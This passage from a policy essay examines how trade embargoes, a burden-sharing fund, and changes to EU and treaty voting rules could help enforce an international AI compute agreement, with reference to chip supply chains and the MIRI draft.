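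**Alternative suppliers** take longer to prepare. Without Taiwanese chips, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen would lose production of up to 1.9 million vehicles in 2026. Bloomberg's analysts expect that number to fall only to about 1 million by 2030, as new factories open in the United States and Europe. Baqaee and colleagues find that reducing dependence on China gradually costs much less than ending it suddenly.

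Reducing trade with a rival too much can be dangerous. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, model a dispute in which two rivals negotiate to avoid war and neither knows exactly how much the other fears it. When the rivals trade less, each would lose less in a war and so has weaker reasons for restraint. In the model, an American tariff of 13% on Chinese goods would maximise consumption in peacetime, but the best tariff falls to 8% once the risk of war is included. The same could be true of an AI agreement, because China would have less to lose by cheating if it no longer needed Western customers. Governments could limit this danger by securing a few essential products and leaving most trade alone.

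**A burden-sharing fund** would address the unequal losses, which the MIRI draft does not. In an invented example, one member produces $30 trillion a year and loses 1% of it from an embargo, while another produces $2 trillion and loses 10%. Together they lose $500 billion, about 1.6% of their joint output. If the larger member pays the smaller one about $170 billion, each loses the same 1.6%. The payment raises the larger member's loss by about half a percentage point and cuts the smaller one's by more than eight. Drezner's research suggests that such payments can hold a coalition together. The fund should base payments on what companies and households bought before the embargo, as Germany did with gas, so that they still gain by using less.

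The promise would be hard to keep, because the largest economy would usually pay and its voters would see the money going abroad. Members could make it more credible by paying into the fund every year from the start.

Changing the EU's decision rules may be the easiest reform. The EU could pass its gas ban because it found a legal basis that required a majority instead of unanimity. It still lacks such a basis for acting on Taiwan. Leonard reports that Cyprus routinely vetoes any discussion of the island, fearing a precedent for its own dispute with Turkey, and that officials sometimes meet in smaller groups to get around governments close to Beijing. Officials expect to have only hours to respond to a major escalation.

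An AI agreement with the same flaw would fail against its most important members. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over findings against themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses the nuclear treaty as its model. Under that treaty, serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where both countries also have a veto. A better rule would exclude the accused state from the vote and start agreed sanctions automatically unless a majority of the others voted to stop them. Members could also make it a violation to refuse inspectors access to a site or its power readings. Governments would then have less to argue about, because a refusal is visible even if nobody can prove what the chips were doing.

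Washington and Beijing would probably reject both rules. Other countries could adopt them anyway, and some have unusual leverage. ASML is Dutch, and two of the three companies that make the memory for AI chips, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. If the Netherlands and South Korea agreed in advance to stop supplying any state that refused inspection, they could slow even a very large violator's next training run. They would risk retaliation from their biggest customers, and if the violator were the United States, South Korea would be defying the ally that protects it.
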